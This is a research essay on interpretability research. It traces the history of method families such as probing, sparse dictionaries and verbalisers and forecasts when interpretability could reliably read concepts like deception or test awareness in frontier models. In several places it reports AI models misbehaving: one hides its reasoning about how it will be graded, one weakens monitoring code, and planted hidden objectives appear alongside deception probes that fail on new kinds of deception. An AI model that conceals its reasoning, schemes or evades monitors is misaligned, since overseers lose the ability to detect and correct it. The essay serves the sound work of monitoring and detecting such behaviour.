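In the table, evidence for a cause is strong if the dates fit and the people who changed methods gave it as their reason. It is moderate if only one of these holds or if another cause appeared at the same time, and weak if the cause is merely plausible. Cheaper computation is not the best-supported cause of any shift. The price of computation fell too steadily to explain sudden changes, and the drop mostly let people scale up methods they had already chosen.

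| Shift | Best-supported cause | Already present without the same effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps spread, 2013–2017 | New image models after AlexNet | Back-propagated gradients, from 1986 | Moderate |
| Probing spreads in language research, 2016–2019 | New venues, and later BERT | Probes on recurrent networks, before BERT | Moderate |
| Some vision researchers turn from saliency maps to circuits, 2018–2020 | Failed controls | Criticism of saliency maps in 2016 | Moderate |
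| Language researchers add interventions to probing, 2018–2020 | Failed controls | A warning from an untrained network in 2016 | Moderate |
| Circuit research moves to language models, 2021–2022 | GPT-3, with a newly funded community | Concern about AI risk, for about a decade | Strong |
| SAEs take over, 2023–2024 | Belief in superposition, then Anthropic's prestige | Sparse dictionaries for word vectors in 2017 | Strong for the belief, moderate for the prestige |
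| Many researchers leave SAEs, 2025 | Defeats by simpler methods | Criticism of poor reconstruction in 2024 | Strong |
| Probes return, 2022–2026 | Need for cheap monitoring | Probes without this use, from 2015 | Moderate |
| Lenses and verbalisers gain attention, 2024–2026 | Models that can write descriptions, and need to read unwritten reasoning | The logit lens, from 2020 | Weak |
| Two company teams adopt nearer-term aims, 2025–2026 | Practical safety needs, plus disappointment with SAEs at DeepMind | A safety rationale for reverse engineering in 2021 | Strong |

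## How often a new method family appeared

Several of the ten shifts in the table above involved no new method. Researchers returned to probes in 2022, for example, and the two company teams mainly changed their goals. New families appeared less often than attention shifted, and how often depends on a few decisions about what to count.

### Rules for the count

A candidate counts as a new family if no earlier family applied the same basic operation to the same kind of question. A method that only chains methods from existing families doesn't count, however useful it is.

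The count also depends on whether methods with ancestors in another field qualify as new. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 blog post, argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and older research on neural networks. In 1959, neuroscientists were already looking for the stimulus that most excites a cell, and they test what a brain region does by cooling or burning it. If such ancestors disqualified a method, almost nothing since 2013 would count as new. The middle count below includes methods with such ancestors, because a forecaster wants to know how often researchers gain a new way to study networks, whether they invent it or borrow it. However, researchers may run out of methods worth borrowing, and a count of past arrivals can't be used to predict when that will happen.

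The choice of date also affects which families fall inside the period. Activation maximisation, for example, dates from 2009 but became popular only around 2015–2017. The middle count dates each family from when someone first applied the operation to a neural network or to vectors that a network had learned, and it includes only families that several groups now use.

The period is the 13 years from December 2013, when gradient saliency maps for deep image classifiers appeared, and the count excludes those maps. The dates of wide use in the table are rough.

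| Candidate | First statement | Wide use | Nearest ancestor | Middle count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | 2009 | 2015–2017 | Search for a brain cell's best stimulus, 1959 | Too early |
| Gradient saliency | 2013 | 2014–2017 | Similar gradients for Bayesian classifiers, 2010 | Starts the clock |
| Probing | 2015 | 2016–2019 | Elman's directions in hidden states, 1991 | Yes |
| Sparse dictionaries | 2017 | 2023–2024 | Sparse coding of photographs, 1996 | Yes |
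| Concept activation vectors | 2017 | About 2018 | Probing and gradient saliency | No, a combination |
| Training-data attribution | 2017 | About 2020 | Influence functions in statistics, 1974 | No, asks about the data |
| Causal intervention | 2018 | 2022 | Causal mediation analysis, brain lesions | Yes |
| Lenses | 2020 | About 2023 | Probes for a network's final classes, 2016 | Yes, narrowly |
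| Verbalisers | 2024 | 2026 | Activation patching and probing | Yes |
| Attribution graphs | 2025 | 2025 | Dictionaries and gradient attribution | No, a combination |
| Parameter decomposition | 2025 | Not yet | Weight masking, 1988 | Not yet |

Circuits have no row because they are something researchers look for, and researchers find them in language models by causal intervention. The 2017 date for dictionaries refers to their use on word vectors. Dating them from their first use on transformers, a few years later, would not change the count.

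The five families that count came into wide use an average of about three years after they were first stated. Probing took one year and dictionaries took six.

### Borderline cases

Concept activation vectors combine a probe's classifier with the gradient used in saliency maps, both of which existed by 2017. They also address a similar question to saliency maps, but about concepts instead of pixels. Similarly, attribution graphs trace influence between dictionary entries to address a question that circuit researchers were already asking.

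Training-data attribution estimates how a model would differ if it had trained on different examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers influence functions, the best-known attribution technique, in its history of interpretability, and Barez and colleagues give attribution a long chapter. A different count could reasonably include it, but it explains where a behaviour came from, while the other families explain what the trained network represents or computes.

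Lenses are the hardest case because they closely resemble probes. They count as a new family because a lens can show words that nobody was looking for. They also spread beyond their original use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe versions for predicting later tokens and for models that generate images.

For verbalisers, the doubt is about how widely the method was adopted. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) credit Pan and colleagues with introducing the task and the training method in 2024, and say that later work had used the approach only for narrow purposes. Their own verbalisers handled models and questions unlike those in training. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

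By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had rebuilt the natural language autoencoder, the newer verbaliser design, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It tests, among other things, whether a description of the activations reveals a blogger's age group or an essayist's native language. This is enough to count verbalisers as a new method family, though the research community is small. Four people who worked on activation oracles also worked on the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

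### Taking the weights apart

Most methods since 2013 study activations, the results of a network's computation. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides up the weights that perform the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network does not need everything it has learned for every input. If part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part should not affect inputs unrelated to the sky. The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input.

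The edge network from the beginning of this history can be divided in this way. Its first-layer weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first part feeds $h_1$ and the second feeds $h_2$. At the input (0.9, 0.2), $h_2$ is zero, so deleting or halving the second part leaves the output at 0.7. If the right pixel is brighter, the first part can be deleted or halved without changing the output.

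The original algorithm worked only on toy models, partly because every part took as much memory as the whole network. It also succeeded only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. Each is a matrix of *rank one*, which reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. They also trained a function to predict how important each part is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply a part with importance $g$ by

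$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and require the network's output to stay the same. A part with $g = 1$ keeps its full size, while one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the values of $r$ that do the most damage, because random values rarely include the worst combination. They also added a penalty on parts that the network uses often. The edge network needs this penalty because its whole weight matrix already has rank one, so limiting the rank gives no reason to split it. Suppose the left pixel is brighter in 50 of 100 inputs and the right pixel in the other 50. The undivided matrix is needed 100 times, and the two parts are needed 50 times each, so counting uses gives no reason to split it either. The penalty multiplies each part's uses by $\log_2(1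 + \text{uses})$. Up to a constant factor, that gives about 666 for the undivided matrix and 567 for the two parts together, so splitting the matrix lowers the penalty.

They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active parts. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each token. The parts reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active elements than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective.

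The division into important and unimportant parts was also fragile. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, removing parts labelled unimportant changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some of those parts mattered in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of this fragility is harmless because nobody would remove those exact combinations in practice, but they expect that better methods could reduce it a good deal.

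Both the question and the operation look new, although Braun and colleagues acknowledge drawing on dictionaries, causal mediation analysis and older work on masking weights. Parameter decomposition is not yet widely used. One team, which moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire, led all three papers. Outside that team, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, recovered the two steps of an induction head in a toy model and found parts of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

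### From a count to a probability

The middle count therefore has five families: probing, sparse dictionaries, causal intervention, lenses and verbalisers. Five new families in 13 years give a rate of $\lambda = 5/13$, or about 0.38 a year.

To turn this into a forecast, one can treat arrivals as a *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. The probability of $n$ arrivals in $t$ years is then

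$$P(n) = \frac{(\lambda t)^n e^{-\lambda t}}{n!}, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Over three years, the expected number of new families is $\lambda t = 3 \times 5/13 = 1.15$. The chance of no new family is $e^{-1.15}$, or about 32%, so the chance of at least one is about 68%.

Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% interval runs from 0.15 a year, at which five or more arrivals in 13 years would happen only 5% of the time, to 0.81 a year, at which five or fewer would happen only 5% of the time. The probability of at least one new family in three years is 37% at the lower rate and 91% at the higher one.

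The strict count excludes any candidate whose operation had already been used in any field. That rules out dictionaries and causal intervention. It also rules out probing, because neuroscientists had trained linear classifiers on brain recordings before 2015. Lenses are excluded because of earlier probes, which leaves only verbalisers. The loose count includes every candidate in the table that was first described after 2013, even if it combines older methods or has few users.

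| Count | Families | Rate per year (90% interval) | At least one more in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0.08 (0.004–0.36) | 21% (1–67%) |
| Middle, without lenses | 4 | 0.31 (0.11–0.70) | 60% (27–88%) |
| **Middle** | **5** | **0.38 (0.15–0.81)** | **68% (37–91%)** |
| Middle, with parameter decomposition | 6 | 0.46 (0.20–0.91) | 75% (45–93%) |
| Loose | 9 | 0.69 (0.36–1.21) | 87% (66–97%) |

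Changing one disputed classification moves the middle estimate by seven or eight percentage points, much less than the width of its interval. The choice between strict and loose rules has a far larger effect.

The 68% is the chance that someone will first state a new family by the end of 2029 and that several groups will eventually use it, even if they start after 2029. With an average wait of about three years, a family that appears in 2028 might not be established until 2031.

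### Reasons to distrust the rate

The middle count leaves out saliency because its period starts with saliency, and counting the event that starts a period makes the rate too high. Including it would give six families and a rate of 0.46 a year. The starting date still affects the rate because the years after AlexNet were unusually productive. A count from 1991, after Elman's work on hidden states, would add activation maximisation and saliency to the five, giving seven families in 35 years, or 0.20 a year.

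People also forget methods that did not catch on. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* gives an example of work that the field may have overlooked, a 2013 paper in which David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied recurrent networks by finding the states in which their activity settles. That paper came slightly too early to affect the count, but the table may be missing similar work from later years. Such omissions don't bias a count of families that people ended up using, but they do mean that a newly proposed method is less likely to last than the table might suggest.

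The count may leave out recent families, such as parameter decomposition, that have not had time to spread. If the count stops at the end of 2023, four of the five families had appeared in ten years, a rate of 0.40 per year, so this bias seems small.

Many more researchers now work on interpretability. In one database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found four works on "interpretable machine learning" from 2014 and 960 from 2024, though part of that growth reflects the spread of the phrase. Three of the five method families date from 2018 or earlier and two from 2020 or later, whereas nearly all would be recent if families arrived in proportion to papers. The additional researchers have produced many variants without clearly speeding up the arrival of new families. Perhaps new families depend more on new kinds of model, as verbalisers probably did, than on the number of people looking for them, or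 perhaps the easiest ideas came first. A forecast that more researchers will bring more families needs to explain why this hasn't happened so far.

If new models do lead to new method families, arrivals are not independent and will tend to cluster, so the Poisson intervals would be too narrow.

### Published histories disagree

Other people have divided up the same years, but their lists differ too much for us to check the middle count against any of them.

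Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability, all from 2020 to 2023, or nearly three a year. Most, such as path patching and the ACDC algorithm, would count as variants or applications under the rules above. The list leaves out the logit lens, although they describe it in detail elsewhere in the survey.

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* counts only two "waves" since about 2012. In its account, researchers in the first wave showed that networks contain interpretable structure, but polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and dictionaries, and entered its own crisis in 2025. That makes one completed change in 13 years, so the rates in these two histories differ by a factor of more than 30. The post suggests parameter decomposition as a possible basis for a third wave, but stresses that it isn't one yet. Its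 author is on the team that developed parameter decomposition, which is a reason for some caution.

Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research into three threads with different aims: building models that are interpretable by design, explaining single decisions, and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. Probes, circuits and dictionaries all belong to the last thread, so a move from one to another would not count as a change in this scheme. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", which would mean it has never had a settled approach to replace.

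Sawant and Krejčí describe each new method family as a response to the limitations of the previous one. In their account, saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explained only which inputs mattered, so researchers turned to probes, then to attention maps, and finally to circuits and sparse autoencoders. The limitations they describe are real, but the order is partly wrong. Köhn's probes appeared in 2015, before LIME and SHAP, so probing can't have been a response to their limitations.

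Some of this disagreement comes from scope, since a history of mechanistic interpretability need not cover saliency maps. But even histories with the same scope count different things, including papers, aims and shared assumptions. A base rate for "new methods" therefore means little without the rules used to count them.

### Replacement or accumulation

The account of waves draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described how sciences abandon one framework for another after too many unexplained results. It fits how researchers' attention shifted fairly well, since many left saliency maps and, later, sparse autoencoders after results they could not explain away.

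It fits the tools less well, because all five families in the middle count were still in use in 2026, as was saliency. New methods also reuse old operations. The R-lens takes its rules from relevance propagation, and Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attribution to trace influence between the parts of their decomposed model.

Revivals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that new methods replace old ones. Besides the return to probes, several groups went back to single neurons in 2026, even though the first wave had ended because those neurons seemed messy.

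Interpretability methods therefore seem to accumulate, with researchers' attention moving back and forth among them. The rate above measures only how fast new families are added. In 2026, one of the main ways companies monitored their models for deception was with a linear classifier of the kind Köhn had trained in 2015, though someone considering the problem in 2021 might have expected the solution to come from a new family.

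## What the record implies for forecasts about high-level concepts

The roughly 68% chance of another method family by the end of 2029 is a forecast about researchers' tools. People who worry about deceptive models want to know whether anyone will be able to tell from a model's activations that it is deceiving them. Forecasting that requires deciding in advance what would count as success.

### A target that could be scored

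Suppose a team announces that it can read a high-level concept, such as "this is a test", in a language model. The announcement could count as a hit if it meets six conditions:

1. The team names the concept before testing, and takes its labels from something other than the readout, such as how it built the scenarios.
2. The model is among the most capable that any company offers at the time.
3. The readout reaches an AUROC of at least 0.9 on kinds of situations that were absent from the data used to build it.
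4. Changing the activations behind the readout changes the model's behaviour as predicted, and clearly more than equally large random changes do.
5. The readout beats a language model that simply reads the same transcript. Anything more elaborate than a linear probe must also beat a linear probe.
6. A second group gets a similar result, on the same model or another one.

The first condition is hard to check because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what a model believes about being tested. They instead compared inputs that should make it more or less suspicious. For the third condition, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* provides a template. It tests probes under four difficulties: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and data unlike the training data. Deception is likely to involve all four at once. The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary,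 but two people can check whether it has been met, which they can't do with a word like "reliably".

The target is deliberately narrow. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers the field good at qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", so it prefers gathering evidence about one suspicious action to trying to prove that a model is aligned. For example, it might investigate whether a model that weakened some monitoring code was scheming or confused. Similarly, success with one concept would not show whether the model has other harmful ones.

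An experiment from November 2025 shows what evidence for the fourth condition can look like. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to an interaction between dictionary entries that detect harm and an entry for refusal, which together stop the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal entry alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

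Guessing between two options would score about 50%, while a model that always chose the wrong answer on purpose would score near zero. The 48.1% score is therefore somewhat more consistent with a model that can no longer access the answer than with one that is withholding it, although a mixture of honest and withheld answers could produce the same average. The intervention is convincing, but the 93% comes from the same 129 questions, and the model was small and about a year old.

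As of December 2026, none of the best-known results on high-level concepts meets every condition. For test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, dictionary entries did no better than a simple steering vector. Natural language autoencoders helped to find a hidden objective, but researchers had planted it. Deception probes often fail on new kinds of deception.

### Why a new method is not yet progress

A new family of methods usually comes with a readout and a few striking examples. These can satisfy the first two conditions, but the other four require separate work, which may not succeed. For example, researchers found entries for flattery and deception in sparse dictionaries ten months before the dictionaries did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

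Progress can also come without a new family of methods. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, for example, is a variant of the Jacobian lens. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, also introduced no new family. It reports representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence the model's outputs.

### From first statement to first causal test

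The table gives, for each family, the year it was first stated and the year researchers first used it to intervene on a high-level concept. It leaves out gender and sentiment, which researchers tested earlier. Counting gender would shorten the lag for causal intervention from five years to two. Finding an overlooked early experiment would also shorten a lag.

| Family | First statement | First causal test on a high-level concept | Lag in years | Did the result hold up? |
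|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | None, since they score inputs | – | – |
| Probing | 2015 | Truth, 2023 | 8 | Partly: some truth probes read backwards when the model lies |
| Sparse dictionaries | 2017 | Flattery and deception, 2024 | 7 | Steering works, but without a clear advantage over simpler methods |
| Causal intervention | 2018 | Honesty, 2023 | 5 | Largely: steering also changed test awareness in 2025 |
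| Lenses | 2020 | Test awareness, 2026 | 6 | Unsettled: the intervention may have worked by blocking words |
| Verbalisers | 2024 | Expected reward, 2026 | 2 | Too early, and the setting was a toy |
| Parameter decomposition | 2025 | None yet | – | – |

The five lags average 5.6 years, but that average is a poor predictor of the lag for the next family. The first statements are spread over nine years, while all five causal tests fall between 2023 and 2026. Researchers could hardly test for deception in 2016, when no language model was capable of much deception. The lags therefore mostly reflect how long it took for suitable models to become available. Those models will already exist for a family that appears in 2027, so its lag will probably be closer to the two years for verbalisers.

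The rows are also not independent. Testing whether a model uses the direction a probe has found requires intervening on that direction, so the 2023 results on truth and honesty belong partly to probing and partly to intervention.

A causal test alone doesn't count as success, because the result must also be compared with simple baselines and repeated by another group. Comparisons with baselines came eight to ten months after the 2024 demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, so it seems fair to add about a year to a forecast for both steps.

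### A worked forecast for 2029 and 2036

Researchers could hit the target with methods they already have or with a family nobody has stated yet. For existing methods, let $T$ be the number of years in which people have tried without a hit. Assume that hits arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one hit in the next $t$ years is then

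$$P_{\text{existing}} = 1 - \frac{T}{T + t} = \frac{t}{T + t}$$

May 2024 is a sensible starting point because that is when Anthropic first steered a commercial model with dictionary entries for abstract concepts. That makes $T = 2.6$, so the chance is $3/5.6$, or 54%, over three years and $10/12.6$, or 79%, over ten.

For new families, let $\lambda$ be the arrival rate, $L$ the years from first statement to a checked result, and $q$ the chance that a family ever gets that far. A family stated less than $L$ years before the deadline comes too late, so

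$$P_{\text{new}} = 1 - e^{-\lambda q\,(t - L)} \quad \text{for } t > L, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

None of the five families in the middle count has produced a hit. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the same kind of even-handed assumption, gives the next family a chance of $(0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1/7$. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1 - P_{\text{existing}})(1 - P_{\text{new}})$.

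| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of attempts with existing methods | First probes, 2015 ($T = 11$) | Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 ($T = 2.6$) | Sonnet 4.5 audit, September 2025 ($T = 1.2$) |
| New families per year ($\lambda$) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Years to a checked result ($L$) | 6.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that a new family gets there ($q$) | 1/20 | 1/7 | 2/5 |
| **Hit by the end of 2029** | **21%** | **54%** | **79%** |
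| **Hit by the end of 2036** | **49%** | **86%** | **99%** |

The low column uses the pessimistic value for every assumption and the high column uses the optimistic one, so the range between them is wider than a 90% interval would be. All three columns also assume that research continues at roughly its present scale, and that companies either test their own best models or let others test them.

The forecast depends little on how often new families appear, although that rate took the most work to estimate. In the central column, new families contribute nothing by 2029, because a family first stated after December 2026 would not have a checked result until 2030. By 2036 they add only seven percentage points. Doubling the rate would raise the 2036 figure from 86% to 90%.

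The starting date and the assumption that all rates were equally plausible matter much more. That assumption favors high rates. Replacing it with the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to low rates, lowers the figures for existing methods to 32% by 2029 and 55% by 2036.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the field's best-known forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He expected interpretability to become a dependable tool for finding what is wrong with very capable models, a "true 'MRI for AI'", and said he would "bet strongly" on this happening within 5–10 years. It is too early to score the forecast, since that period ends between 2030 and 2035.

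The bet was on the field's trajectory at the time, and the recent advances behind it were mostly sparse dictionaries and the circuits traced with them. Amodei cited over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. But Google DeepMind's team had published its negative results on sparse autoencoders a month earlier. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has since changed its aims too. If the MRI arrives on time, it may well come from different methods.

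The same essay states Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and it doesn't list the problems or set a threshold for "reliably". If "by 2027" means the start of that year, Anthropic has almost certainly missed it, because even deception detectors still fail on kinds of deception they weren't built for. If it means the end of 2027, Anthropic could still meet it but would need to improve a great deal in a year.

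A less famous prediction in the essay has been more accurate. Amodei thought tests of a model's internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. Anthropic has since used interpretability in its pre-release audits of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the Mythos Preview audit, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders revealed that the model had reasoned about how it would be graded but had not written this down. It is harder to judge from outside whether the tests are a "key part" of the release decision.

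Sceptics have a mixed record too. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued that auditing deception with interpretability was out of reach, that researchers probably couldn't list a model's features, and that other methods would probably serve any goal of interpretability better. Reviewing these claims later, Ségerie called "out of reach" a little too strong, and admitted to having been too confident and to being surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked.

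As of December 2026, the claim about auditing is wrong for planted objectives, since several teams have found them with the help of interpretability, and unsettled for deception that arises on its own. The claim about doing better without interpretability held in many comparisons up to 2025, but auditing agents with natural language autoencoders beat the baselines in 2026 and are one of the better counterexamples. The concession about sparse autoencoders has held up worst. Ségerie made it after the impressive demonstrations but before the main comparisons with simpler methods, so the original doubts now look more justified than Ségerie thought.

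### Whether to use a base rate at all

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people plan from the details of their own project and neglect how comparable projects turned out. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave the example of a team in Israel, with Kahneman among its members, that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team took eight years. Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects called *reference class forecasting*. Forecasters choose a class of comparable past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. The method works best with dozens of finished cases and an obvious class, and interpretability has neither. The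 2029 forecast for existing methods moves from 21% to 54% depending on whether we count years since the first probe or years since the first test on a commercial model.

The simplest argument against the base rate is that five families with no successes are very little evidence. This is correct, but it gives no reason to think the estimate is too high rather than too low, so the range should be wider and the central estimate should stay at 54%.

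A second objection is that the field has changed. Until about 2025, few researchers tried to beat simple baselines on tasks that mattered for safety, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now makes this a working rule for one large team. The record from the years when few tried is weak evidence of how hard it is to succeed. The central estimate already leaves out most of those years because it starts in 2024, so a correction of 5 percentage points seems enough.

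Cammarata thinks the outlook may be "far better than we thought", and reports similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If he is right, researchers will find candidate concepts with less effort, but they will still have to check each one on unseen data and against a baseline. So the estimate shouldn't change until other groups have tested his hypothesis.

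AI systems that do research are a stronger reason to expect faster progress. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked alone on ten categories of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models. It found fixes that raised scores on the target benchmarks in all ten categories without making the models less capable.

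In that experiment, Claude changed how models behave and did not read their internal states. But the experiment shows what such agents can do when a benchmark measures their success, and a scorable target for reading concepts would provide such a benchmark. The agents would also produce false successes faster. If an agent tries 1,000 worthless readouts and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 will pass. That makes fresh test data and a second group more important, and limits how much the extra speed helps. Ten points seems reasonable for 2029.

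However, the models themselves are also changing in ways that make them harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn of a widening gap between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it. Google DeepMind's team points out that most interpretability methods deal with a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, while the most interesting behaviour of leading models unfolds over long stretches of written reasoning. Each token in that reasoning involves a random choice, so researchers can't follow gradients through it. Editing the text may also produce something the model would never have written.

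One partial solution is to rerun the reasoning many times. Researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. If it does so 40 times from before the sentence and 85 times from after it, the sentence raised the chance of a right answer by 45 percentage points. This identifies the steps that matter, but it doesn't read the activations behind them, and it works only while models reason in words. Google DeepMind's team thinks it likely that the field will eventually shift to models that reason in vectors.

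The target requires a model that is among the best of its day, so every such change can make a nearly finished result obsolete. Retraining a probe takes little compute, so this is more of a recurring delay than a barrier. It should lower the forecast by about 10 points.

The history of early optimism supports staying close to the base rate. In 2024 a public prediction market put the chance that sparse dictionaries or something similar would beat baselines on a practical task within a year at 63%, but they did not beat the baselines in the most prominent comparisons of the following months. Amodei's bet and Ségerie's concession both came within about a year of striking demonstrations. Confidence just after a demonstration has been a poor guide to later results, and the two upward corrections above rest partly on recent demonstrations, so their total should be cut from 15 points to 10.

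Interpretability methods have also repeatedly failed controls, for example by producing plausible explanations of random networks. The six conditions would catch many such failures, but a result could meet all six and still fail a control that nobody had thought to require. That possibility lowers the forecast by another 5 points.

Together these corrections lower the central estimate for the end of 2029 from 54% to about 50%, with a plausible range of 25% to 75%. Their sizes are judgments, and someone who expects AI agents to transform the field within two years could reasonably estimate 70%. For the end of 2036, 80% seems better than the calculated 86%, with a range of 55% to 95%, because the formula tends to favor high rates and models could become quite unlike today's in ten years. In the near term, the announcement of a new method family should barely change these numbers. The 2029 estimate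 should rise a lot if a second group repeats the test-awareness results on a current model and beats a monitor that only reads the transcript.
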